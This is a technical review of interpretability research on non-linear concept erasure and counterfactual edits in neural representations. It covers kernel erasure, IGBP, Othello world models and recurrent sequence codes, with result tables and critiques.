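They tested what they call the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis. It holds that some single kernel captures the whole gender concept, so that if one erases gender in that kernel's feature space and maps the result back, no non-linear classifier can recover it. They erased gender with five kinds of kernel and two mixtures of them, in 31 settings, and trained new classifiers on the edited word vectors. Some classifiers used the same kernel and settings as the erasure. Others used different kernels or settings, and one was a neural network with a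 single hidden layer of 128 units.

The table gives the accuracy of gender prediction after erasure, in per cent.

| Kernel used for erasure | Settings tried | Same kernel and settings, average | Same kernel and settings, range | Polynomial kernel with other settings | One-hidden-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 18 | 59 | 49–93 | 98 | 97 |
| RBF | 3 | 69 | 49–89 | 98 | 97 |
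| Laplace | 3 | 75 | 62–88 | 98 | 97 |
| Linear | 1 | 54 | 54 | 98 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 4 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 97 |
| Learned mixture | 1 | 69 | 69 | 98 | 97 |
| Uniform mixture | 1 | 49 | 49 | 98 | 97 |

The network recovers gender with 97 per cent accuracy after every one of the 31 erasures, although the averages against the same kernel, from 49 to 75 per cent, suggest partial protection. The network isn't an especially strong adversary. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that a similar network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, underestimates leakage, and that much earlier work on erasure used such a network as the non-linear test.

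The hypothesis requires a kernel for which the last two columns are near 50, and none of the 31 kernels comes close. Ravfogel and colleagues say both that the results don't support the hypothesis and that they contradict it. The first wording is safer, because 31 failures cannot prove that no suitable kernel exists.

Erasure with the linear kernel did about as well as erasure with the others against these new adversaries. It also brought a sigmoid adversary and a uniform-mixture adversary down to 49 per cent, so the low figures for those two kernels in the table are not evidence that non-linear erasure did better. Mueller and colleagues cite KCE for the claim that non-linear erasure tends to do better than linear erasure, but KCE's tests against new adversaries give that claim little support.

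Ravfogel and colleagues also conclude that the representations encode gender non-linearly, because kernel classifiers can still predict it after linear erasure. But they labelled each word male or female by its position along a single direction, so classifiers that succeed after erasure must be using other information in the vector that correlates with that position. This correlation makes gender hard to remove, but it doesn't show that the vectors lack a linear encoding of gender.

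### The approximation and the map back

Gender could have survived because of the 1,024-number approximation, the projection or the map back. The projection worked, since a linear classifier on the erased features performed at chance. But after the map back, an adversary with the same kernel and settings reached up to 93 per cent accuracy. The approximation, the map back or both must account for this difference. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, because the adversaries on the edited vectors used the exact kernel instead of the approximate features.

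Leakage to the same kernel also rises with γ. For the RBF kernel, it is 49 per cent at γ = 0.1, 68 per cent at 0.15 and 89 per cent at 0.2. With a larger γ, similarity falls faster with distance, so 1,024 landmarks probably capture less of the kernel. A larger γ can also make the kernel a stronger adversary, because it can pick out finer patterns. Either effect could explain the trend.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the lack of transfer to the feature map, which changes with the kernel and its settings, but this doesn't explain the lack of transfer between polynomial kernels of the same degree. For any positive γ and α, the features of (γ x·y + α)³ are all products of up to three entries of the input vector. The settings change only the scale of each feature, and a linear probe can compensate by adjusting its weights. So if the edited vectors hid gender from every linear probe on the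 features for γ = 0.05, they would also hide it from every linear probe on the features for γ = 0.5.

After erasure with γ = 0.05, the matching degree-3 adversary scored 49 per cent, but the degree-3 adversary with γ = 0.5 scored 98. Gender must therefore have remained in the feature space from which KCE was meant to remove it, and the matching adversary failed to find it. This is likely because the adversaries were support vector machines, which penalise large weights. At γ = 0.05 the products of three entries are about 30 times smaller than at γ = 0.5, so the classifier would need weights about 30 times larger to use them. The score of 49 per cent did not vary between runs, which would also fit a classifier that gave every word the same answer. Some of the apparent protection in the table may therefore be due to weak adversaries.

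Ravfogel and colleagues checked the map back from kernel space by comparing the features of the edited vectors with the erased features. The relative error averaged 1.81 per cent and ranged from 0.45 to 7.94 per cent. These low errors are less reassuring than they seem, because the feature vectors are largely alike. All the word vectors have length one, so with the RBF kernel at γ = 0.1 any two words have a similarity of at least 0.67. The gender direction may therefore make up only a small part of each feature vector, and a network that returned every word unchanged might also have a small error. The paper does not report the error for such a network.

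Much of the measured failure seems to come from the steps after the projection. If those steps had succeeded with the RBF kernel, so that no linear probe could recover gender from the edited vectors' features, no classifier of any kind could have recovered it. Later methods based on statistical dependence use this fact directly. But as the four points show, better engineering alone would not guarantee success, because the projection can produce features that no vector has, and the nearest vectors that do exist may still carry the concept.

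### What the edits changed and what they left alone

Erasure weakened gender associations in the word vectors even where classifiers could still recover gender. The WEAT association test compares male and female first names by how much closer each group lies to words for scientific fields than to words for artistic ones. Erasure reduced the difference from 1.56 to about 0.74, whichever kernel Ravfogel and colleagues used. The reduction was also nearly the same for every kernel in two further tests, one on career and family words and the other on mathematics and art words. Linear erasure was enough to produce these reductions. A researcher who measured only word associations would have judged all the methods about equally successful and missed that a small network could still predict gender with 97 per cent accuracy.

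The edits did little damage to other information. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation between the vectors and the human ratings was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 afterwards. In a separate trial on BERT representations of short biographies, erasure with the RBF kernel lowered the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 76.93 to 74.19 per cent. Such small losses are good if the method removed the concept, but they would also be expected if it removed little. For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues do not report how well a classifier could still predict gender.

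### A spectral version without the map back

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, used kernels for erasure without setting up a game. Their linear method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the covariance between the representations and the concept labels, then deletes the few directions in which it is largest. The kernel version, kSAL, does the same in feature space, using one table of similarities for the representations and another for the labels.

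They also tested gender in GloVe vectors. After linear SAL had deleted as many as 30 directions, non-linear classifiers could still predict gender. After kSAL had deleted two, accuracy fell from 99.9 to 44.5 per cent with the polynomial kernel and from 95.7 to 50.2 per cent with the RBF kernel. (The words were evenly balanced, so 44.5 per cent is worse than guessing, and reversing every answer would give 55.5.)

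Shao and colleagues obtained these figures, which look much better than KCE's, on an easier test. In each case they used the same kernel to erase gender and to look for it afterwards, and they did not map the features back to ordinary vectors. The fair comparison is therefore with KCE's 50.59 per cent inside its feature space, where both methods succeed. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel captures only a specific type of non-linearity and that an adversary might exploit other correlations.

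They also trained a classifier to predict professions from the erased features of biographies, with mixed results. Because the processing was slow, they used only 15,000 training examples. They measured bias by comparing, within each profession, how often the classifier identified it correctly for men and for women. With the polynomial kernel, profession accuracy stayed at 77 per cent and the gap between the sexes shrank from 0.33 to 0.25. With the RBF kernel, accuracy rose from 61 to 68 per cent, but the gap grew from 0.23 to 0.31. They did not expect accuracy to rise, and they saw significant overfitting with this kernel.

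kSAL outputs kernel features, so only a classifier that takes such features can use them. A causal test would require putting them back into the middle of a language model and running the later layers on them, which is not possible.

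## Moving representations onto a probe's decision boundary (2023)

KCE erased a concept among kernel features and then had to search for vectors in the original space that matched the result. A non-linear probe trained directly on the representations avoids that search, because its gradient gives a direction in which to move each vector. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) used this idea in *Shielded Representations* to develop an erasure method called Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP). It trains a small neural network to predict the concept, moves every representation towards that network's decision boundary, and repeats both steps with a new network. In their tests, IGBP hid gender and dialect from non-linear classifiers better than INLP, R-LACE or KCE, though not completely. They did not test whether a language model uses the information that IGBP removes.

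### The step and the loss behind it

A probe for a concept with two values computes a score f(x) and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). Its decision boundary consists of the points where f(x) = 0 and p = 0.5. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of x, so for a small change δ,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

The shortest δ that makes the right-hand side zero lies along the gradient. Adding it to x gives the IGBP step:

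$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\,\nabla f(x)$$

This is one step of Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0.

Iskander and colleagues derive the step from a loss function. Moving each vector in the direction that increases the probe's cross-entropy loss is one way to mislead the probe, but it would barely move the vectors that encode the concept most strongly. This loss is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct class. Its gradient is ∇f(x) multiplied by 1 − pₜ, with a sign that depends on the class, so the multiplier is 0.4 when pₜ is 0.6 but only 0.001 when pₜ is 0.999.

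They therefore replace cross-entropy with what they call the projective loss:

$$L_P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log p_t - \log(1 - p_t)\right)^2$$

The expression in brackets equals f(x) for one class and −f(x) for the other. Squaring removes the sign, so the loss is f(x)²/2 and its gradient is f(x)∇f(x). The multiplier on ∇f(x) now has size 0.41 when pₜ is 0.6 and 6.9 when pₜ is 0.999. Dividing the gradient by ‖∇f(x)‖² and subtracting the result from x gives the step above.

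The projective loss is the same for both classes, so IGBP needs concept labels to train its probes but not to move a vector. Applying the saved probes in the order they were trained can remove gender information from a new biography's representation without knowing the person's gender. Cross-entropy loss requires a label for every vector. It also keeps pushing a vector that has already crossed the boundary, which could make the vector encode the opposite value.

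If the probe is linear, with score θ·x, its gradient is θ everywhere and the step maps x to x − (θ·x)θ/‖θ‖². This is INLP's projection, so INLP is a special case of IGBP. With a non-linear probe, vectors can each move in a different direction rather than all along the same line.

The probes are networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space into regions and is linear within each one. Iskander and colleagues prove that the step projects a vector onto the boundary of the linear model for its own region. If the vector stays in that region, it lands exactly on the probe's boundary, but if it crosses into another region, it may miss. For example, the one-variable probe f(x) = x + 3·max(0, x − 1) has a score of 5 and a slope of 4 at x = 2. The step moves x to 2 − 5/4 = 0.75, where the slope is 1 and the score is 0.75 instead of 0.

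### Two probes for the four points

The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have concept A, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have concept B. A probe with the score f = x₁x₂ classifies them perfectly. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so at (1, 1) the score is 1, the gradient is (1, 1) and its squared length is 2. The step is

$$(1, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) = (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

The other three points also move halfway to the origin. The score at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25 rather than zero because the step treats the score as linear, but this probe's score is curved. Repeating the step with the same probe halves the distance to the origin each time. After five rounds, the probe gives the correct class a probability of only 50.02 per cent, so by that measure the concept is nearly gone. But a probe with the score 1,024x₁x₂ gives the correct class the same probability at the moved points as the original probe did at the start. Newly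 trained probes can therefore separate A from B after any number of rounds by using larger weights.

A ReLU probe can give a very different result. The score g = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| also classifies the four points perfectly, and a few ReLU units can compute it. The four points lie on its kinks, where the gradient is undefined, so we can shift them slightly to (1, 0.9), (−1, −0.9), (1, −0.9) and (−1, 0.9). At (1, 0.9), the score is 1.8 and the gradient is (0, 2), so the step moves the point to (1, 0). The B point (1, −0.9) also moves to (1, 0). The other A and B points both move to (−1, 0). The steps leave x₁ unchanged, but no classifier can now recover the concept.

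Both probes have the two axes as their decision boundary, but their scores vary differently away from it. The labels of four points do not determine this variation, so the amount of information one step removes depends partly on chance details of the probe's training.

A vector on a probe's decision boundary may still carry the concept. If two neurons both encode grammatical number and a linear probe reads only the first, moving the vector to the boundary leaves the second unchanged, and another probe can still read number from it. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) write in *MANCE* that such methods retrain probes because a new probe can find what is left once an edit has removed the easiest signal.

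Kumar and colleagues objected that INLP's repeated projections shrink the representations, eventually to zero. Iskander and colleagues replied that IGBP avoids this because steps with a non-linear probe do not reduce the rank of the representations, which is the number of dimensions they span. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because representations can shrink without losing rank. With the first probe above, the four points move closer to zero with every round, even though they still span the plane.

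### What a new classifier could still recover

Iskander and colleagues compared IGBP with INLP, R-LACE and KCE on three datasets. The first was the GloVe vectors from the kernel experiments. The second was Bias in Bios, about 394,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They encoded the biographies with BERT and with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained for longer on more text, using both models as published ("frozen") and after further training to predict professions ("fine-tuned"). The third was a set of tweets in either African American English or Standard American English, with dialect serving as a proxy for the writer's race. They encoded the tweets with DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emoji.

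IGBP's probes had one hidden layer. To measure leakage, the researchers trained a different type of classifier on the edited vectors, a support vector machine with an RBF kernel for GloVe and a network with two hidden layers of 512 units for the rest. The table gives these classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Representations | Before erasure | INLP | R-LACE | KCE | IGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
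| GloVe words | 100 | 94.4 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 69.9 |
| Biographies, frozen BERT | 99.3 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 97.4 | 69.7 |
| Biographies, frozen RoBERTa | 97.3 | 81.3 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 65.7 |
| Biographies, fine-tuned BERT | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 65.5 |
| Biographies, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 99.0 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 65.7 |
| Tweets, DeepMoji | 75.7 | 62.3 | 61.9 | 73.6 | 56.5 |

IGBP has the lowest leakage in every row, mostly by a wide margin. KCE, the other non-linear method, leaks more than INLP in every row. Iskander and colleagues ran KCE with the RBF kernel, which had worked best of the kernels they tried. On the GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy is between 54 and 60 per cent for all four methods, so a linear test alone would not have shown IGBP's advantage.

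A classifier still recovers gender 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time, so the representations still contain a lot of information about gender. In the GloVe vectors, words that had originally leaned towards the same gender also still tended to be near each other. For a list of professions, the researchers counted how many of each word's 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this share with the profession's own original lean. The correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.60 with IGBP and to 0.73 with INLP.

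The paper also measures how easily a classifier learns the concept. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without a classifier, divided by the number needed when a classifier predicts them from the vectors while training on a growing share of the data. A value near 1 means that the vectors barely help. For frozen BERT, compression was 30.8 before erasure, 7.8 after INLP and 1.7 after IGBP. INLP made gender much harder to learn but lowered the accuracy of a fully trained classifier by only 3.5 points. Part of IGBP's effect may also be to make gender harder to learn rather than to remove it, since low accuracy shows only that one classifier with a given amount of data did poorly. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* objects that earlier non-linear methods leave it uncertain whether a concept is gone or just harder to recover.

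Avitan and colleagues later ran IGBP on 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. They took representations from the middle layer and erased gender, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or whether a response was safe. For each method, they chose the round that removed the most while lowering accuracy on another concept, such as profession, by at most one point. A new non-linear probe then scored on average 9.5 points above the majority baseline after IGBP, 14.1 after INLP and 18.3 after LEACE. However, the probe's accuracy was within half a point of the baseline in only 4 of the 37 IGBP cases that met the one-point limit, compared with 7 of 38 for INLP. Avitan and colleagues were promoting their own method, which may have made them less careful in tuning the others. Still, as in the original results, IGBP reduced non-linear leakage more than linear methods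 did but rarely eliminated it.

### Fairness and the cost in accuracy

Erasure could also make a classifier treat groups more equally. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the profession in each biography and the sentiment of each tweet, then measured the gap in true-positive rate between groups. For each profession, this gap is the share of men in it whom the classifier identifies correctly minus the same share for women. They combined the gaps across professions using the root mean square, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. The table gives the combined gap in percentage points, with accuracy on the main task in brackets.

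| Representations | Before erasure | INLP | R-LACE | KCE | IGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, frozen BERT | 15.6 (79.9) | 13.5 (75.7) | 13.5 (79.8) | 13.7 (78.2) | 9.9 (78.8) |
| Biographies, frozen RoBERTa | 19.3 (79.1) | 10.7 (76.8) | 11.8 (78.6) | 13.9 (78.5) | 9.5 (77.5) |
| Biographies, fine-tuned BERT | 13.5 (85.2) | 12.7 (85.1) | 12.9 (85.1) | 12.8 (84.9) | 9.6 (83.7) |
| Biographies, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 14.6 (84.1) | 14.2 (83.8) | 14.2 (83.9) | 14.3 (83.9) | 10.8 (82.9) |
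| Tweets, DeepMoji | 30.2 (73.9) | 17.6 (69.6) | 13.5 (73.0) | 29.3 (72.9) | 9.2 (72.9) |

IGBP has the smallest gap in every row, but its lead over linear erasure varies. On frozen RoBERTa, INLP achieved most of IGBP's reduction but left gender recoverable 81 per cent of the time. On the fine-tuned models, none of the other methods changed the gap much, but IGBP also reduced accuracy the most.

The gap is a poor measure of how much gender information remains, because it can be large even when predictions are independent of gender. Suppose 2 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are nurses. If predictions are independent of gender, the classifier must call equal shares of both groups nurses, say 6 of each. At its most accurate, it would find 100% of the male nurses and 60% of the female nurses, a gap of 40 points. Iskander and colleagues say erasure may help equalise the rate of each prediction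 across groups, but acknowledge that they did not design IGBP to guarantee any fairness measure.

IGBP's loss of accuracy is small partly because of its stopping rule. A run ended when a new probe's accuracy came within two points of always guessing the more common class, or when main-task accuracy on a separate development set fell below 98 per cent of its original value. For frozen RoBERTa, the table's accuracy of 77.5 is 98 per cent of the original 79.1. The competing methods had no minimum accuracy and ran until the kind of leakage they were designed to remove had disappeared, so INLP's four-point loss on frozen BERT does not show how it would have done under the same limit.

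The number of rounds mattered more than the size of the probe. The gap fell quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, while accuracy kept declining slowly. In a separate trial, the researchers ran 50 rounds with probes of different sizes. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the gap noticeably more than a linear one, but making the network up to three times as wide or adding two more hidden layers did not reduce it significantly further. They conclude that one hidden layer is enough to reduce bias in these data. They measured only the gap in this trial, not leakage, so larger probes might still have removed more gender information.

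IGBP reduced gender bias in word associations unevenly. On the WEAT test, the difference between male and female words in their association with science over art fell from 1.63 to 0.19 with IGBP and to 0.74 with KCE. For careers and family, IGBP reduced the difference from 1.69 to 0.21. For mathematics and art, IGBP's 0.73 was only slightly lower than KCE's 0.78. The agreement of word similarities with human ratings fell only from 0.400 to 0.387, about as much as with the other methods.

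### Recoverable, biased or used

These experiments measure how well a new classifier recovers a concept after erasure and how unequally a classifier treats two groups. The kernel paper also measured recovery, but it tested for bias in word associations. Testing a claim about mediation requires changing a variable inside a network and then running the rest of the network. GloVe vectors are not part of a running network. The biography vectors come from the last layer of BERT or RoBERTa, and the researchers passed the edited vectors to a logistic regression they had added, so neither model processed them. Iskander and colleagues list causal intervention among possible future uses of IGBP.

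The narrower profession gap comes closest to a causal result. On frozen BERT, the gap was 13.5 points after linear erasure and 9.9 after IGBP. The profession classifier may have been using gender in some non-linear form, but the difference doesn't establish this. Logistic regression only takes weighted sums of its inputs, yet with 28 professions to choose from, it can still treat men and women differently after linear erasure without containing any non-linear variable for gender, as the four-output example showed. IGBP may also have damaged features that help identify professions and correlate with gender. Elazar and colleagues controlled for damage by deleting random directions and by giving the erased label back. The IGBP experiments include neither control, and a random edit of the same size might have narrowed the gap too.

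Both kinds of error would remain possible if someone used IGBP in an amnesic test. After any number of steps with the smooth probe x₁x₂, the network that outputs the sign of x₁x₂ still answers every question correctly. An analyst who checked only that probe's confidence would conclude that the network ignores the concept. Retraining probes reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because a later layer may compute something that the new probes failed to learn. The analyst could also wrongly conclude that the network uses the concept, because IGBP's probes may rely on features that are merely correlated with it, as INLP's do, and the model may fail because it has lost those features.

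IGBP also doesn't produce a mediator that an experimenter could set. Linear erasure identifies a direction or subspace, and swapping its contents between two runs is a well-defined operation. IGBP produces a sequence of probes, each trained on vectors that the previous ones have already moved. No single number in this sequence represents the concept. (Iskander and colleagues hope to find one probe that is enough on its own, mainly because applying the whole sequence to each new input is slow.)

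IGBP's results fit the claim by Mueller and colleagues that non-linear erasure tends to outperform linear erasure, because it had the lowest leakage in all six comparisons and the smallest gap in all five. KCE's results do not fit the claim, because this non-linear method leaked more than the linear method INLP in every comparison. The advantage is therefore specific to IGBP rather than general to non-linear erasure. It is an advantage in hiding information, a goal that Akbari and colleagues and other later researchers pursued by targeting statistical dependence directly.

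Replacing f(x) in the numerator with f(x) − c would turn the step into a counterfactual edit, moving a vector towards the points where the probe's score is c instead of zero. With a suitable c, the probe would classify a singular subject as plural. Whether the model then answers "are" depends on its later layers.

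## Do networks use non-linear features? Evidence from edits (2018 to 2025)

A trained probe can guide a counterfactual edit as well as an erasure. Researchers have made such edits since 2018, and the network's output has often changed as they predicted. Showing that the network represented the edited variable non-linearly has been harder. The best-known candidate, a network trained on the board game Othello, turned out to have a linear description. The clearest remaining case comes from very small recurrent networks.

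### Following a probe's gradient

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, edited a language model's internal state partway through a sentence. The model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes one word at a time and carries its state forward in two vectors per layer. It had to choose the right verb form when several words separate the verb from its subject, as in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The researchers trained classifiers to predict the verb's number from the state vectors. They paused the model just after the subject, moved the vectors a small step in the direction that reduced the classifiers' error, and then ran the model on the rest of the sentence.

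The edit raised the model's accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on ordinary sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. In the example above, the model slightly preferred "suggest" before the edit and clearly preferred "suggests" after it, while its scores for the words in between barely changed. A rise in accuracy is better evidence than a fall, because random damage would rarely improve a model's grammar. But the experiment provides little evidence about non-linearity, and Csordás and colleagues list it among interventions on linear representations.

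Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, brought non-linear probes into this kind of experiment. If f is the probe, z the representation and c′ the value that the experimenter wants, each step of their edit is in essence

$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha\,\nabla_z\,L\left(f(z),\,c'\right)$$

where L is the probe's loss and α the step size. The probe stays fixed, and only the representation changes. They repeated the step until the loss had not improved for 5,000 steps.

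They applied the method to BERT, using sentences with two possible structures. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the blank can be "were", if she saw both falling, or "was", if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. Their main probes predicted the distance between two words in the sentence's grammatical tree. One of these probes was linear, one had two layers, and one had three. The researchers edited BERT's representations until the probe predicted one of the two trees, then let BERT fill in the blank.

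At layers 4 to 21, editing towards the plural structure with the three-layer probe made plural verbs significantly more likely than editing towards the singular one. A second set of sentences gave similar results. Edits with the linear distance probe also moved BERT's predictions in the expected direction, but less effectively.

A long gradient search can produce a vector that changes the probe's prediction without changing the features the network uses. That seems unlikely here, because the verb changed in the predicted direction even though the search never used BERT's output. If the probe and BERT's later layers relied on unrelated features, there would be no reason to expect that change.

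The method can also give negative results. A probe for each word's depth in the tree was accurate, but edits guided by it had no consistent effect on BERT. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, edits guided by any of the probes had no consistent effect, even though the edited vectors had the intended structure according to the probes. Tucker and colleagues say this suggests, but cannot prove, that the question-answering model had not learned to use the structure.

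The advantage of the deeper probes is weak evidence for a non-linear mediator. They also predicted tree distances better than the linear probe, so their gradients may simply have been more accurate. The linear edits worked to some degree, so the distance was at least partly accessible through linear directions.

### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared linear and non-linear edits more systematically. It scores each edit on completeness (how fully it changes the target concept) and selectivity (how well it leaves other information alone). If two neurons both encode grammatical number, changing only one is incomplete, while overwriting the whole layer is complete but not selective.

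*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a survey, argues that a more powerful edit may change more of the target concept but also cause more collateral damage. Non-linear methods might therefore be more complete but less selective. In the "was" or "were" test, Tucker and colleagues could have missed such damage because they compared the probabilities of only five candidate words, rescaled to sum to one. If an edit had made BERT favour some unrelated word, the score would not have shown it.

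*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* found that every method it tested traded completeness against selectivity. Counterfactual edits were more complete than erasure, and more reliable on the study's overall measure. One counterfactual method and one erasure method differed greatly in reliability although they were otherwise almost identical, so the difference seems to come from setting a new value rather than removing the old one. The most reliable edits also had the most consistent effect on the model's behaviour.

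Non-linear methods were more reliable than linear ones in early and middle layers, but not in later layers. This may be because a language model's final step takes weighted sums, which favors linear encodings in the later layers. But a more reliable edit doesn't establish how the model encodes the concept. A linear method could do badly in an early layer because the encoding there is non-linear, or because the method found only one of several linear copies.

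### A board inside a network

The most influential argument for a non-linear mediator came from a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move.

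The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. This copy made illegal predictions 0.02 per cent of the time on the usual test games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent error on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, compared with about 26 per cent on the untrained network. This comparison removes much of the worry that a flexible probe does the computation itself, since a probe that could work out the board from the raw moves should have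 done better on the untrained network too.

To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues changed the state of one square with the same kind of gradient step as above. They edited only the representation at the latest move. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers also receive information from earlier moves, and that information still matches the old board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's old colour, and the change held only after further edits.

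After a successful edit, the network should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, so it is hard to argue that the edits merely pushed the network towards a remembered game. Poor selectivity also raises the count to some extent, because an edit that accidentally altered other squares would often change which moves the network treated as legal.

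The network therefore used a variable corresponding to the board. Since linear probes had failed to read it, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation seemed essentially non-linear.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but changed the probes' labels from black and white to "mine" and "theirs". At the best layer, their linear probes were 99.6 per cent accurate, slightly better than the 98.7 per cent reached by non-linear probes for black and white.

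Linear edits worked as well. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, the researchers added the probe's "mine" direction to the representation at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors in the predicted moves.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient of a non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
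| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, so a single linear probe for "black" would need opposite directions on alternate turns, which it can't have. If Li and colleagues had trained one linear probe on odd turns and another on even turns, both should have worked. A non-linear probe can learn both cases at once.

This also explains why the gradient edits succeeded. Each edit is made at a single point in a game, when the player to move is fixed. Changing a disc from black to white at that point is the same as changing it from "mine" to "theirs" or from "theirs" to "mine", depending on whose turn it is. The edits were good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, but they would have had the same result whether it represented colour or ownership.

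An interchange intervention between turns could separate colour from ownership. Suppose a square holds a black disc in a run with black to move, and the experimenter copies the linear variable for that square into a run with white to move. The copied value is "mine", so the network should now treat the disc as white. Colour would fail this test. The network needs ownership, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent, although one could call colour a non-linear mediator because it combines ownership with whose turn it is. Some of the network's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier moves, look only at the current player's moves or only at the opponent's, and this is consistent with the network using ownership.

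Nanda and colleagues also consider a hypothetical network that models gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. They suggest that whether this is a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance may depend on the observer. The label makes no difference to interventions in this example because distance is never negative, so copying the neuron's value copies both the distance and its square. Relabelling matters in Othello because colour and ownership are related through a further variable, the turn, and copying one does not copy the other.

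### Symbols stored at different sizes

The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied are a better candidate, because several natural relabellings fail. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are simpler than LSTMs and have a single state vector, to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. During repetition, the network received each symbol it produced as its next input. All other information about the sequence had to pass through the state vector. Networks with 48 and 64 units repeated the whole sequence correctly 95 and 97 per cent of the time, and larger ones, with up to 1,024 units, did so essentially every time.

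The researchers tested three hypotheses about that vector. The first was that it has a separate linear subspace for each position. With the GRU fixed, they trained a rotation of the vector and an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. They then swapped the coordinates for some positions between two runs.

When this failed on the smaller networks, they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. A network that has just produced "b" could find the next symbol by looking up the stored pair that starts with "b". Under this hypothesis, changing one symbol means replacing both pairs that contain it.

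The third hypothesis came from looking at the networks' gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In the 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, so each position had some units of its own. In the 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the same units at a smaller scale than the last. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation.

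A toy version shows how such a code works. Let symbol A be the vector (1, 0) and B be (0, 1), and multiply each successive symbol by another factor of 0.4. The sequence A, B, A becomes

$$(1, 0) + 0.4\,(0, 1) + 0.16\,(1, 0) = (1.16,\ 0.4)$$

The first coordinate is larger, so the network outputs A. It then subtracts A at full size, which leaves (0.16, 0.4), and outputs B. Subtracting 0.4 of B leaves (0.16, 0), and the last output is A. This works for sequences of any length, because the later symbols never add up to more than two-thirds of the current one.

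Adding 0.4 × (1, −1) changes the second symbol from B to A. The vector becomes (1.56, 0), which decodes as A, A, A. But no coordinate is specific to the second position, because the first coordinate records every A in the sequence.

The edit for real networks has the same form:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot \left(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here e is a learned vector for each symbol, and sⱼ is the scale for position j, which can shrink exponentially as j grows. The sign ⊙ means that each unit has its own scale. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the right output, averaged over five training runs.

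| Edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap subspaces for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Replace a symbol at its position's scale | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The networks with 512 and 1,024 units have a linear subspace for each position. Those with 256 units have linear subspaces for pairs of positions, and those with 128 units do about half the time. In the networks with 48 and 64 units, only the scaled edit works.

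But the scaled edit also works on the large networks, so its success alone does not show that a network uses a magnitude code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate the large networks' linear code because the gates in those networks also close in sequence, and a separate scale for each unit is flexible enough to approximate this. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks therefore depends equally on the failure of the linear swaps.

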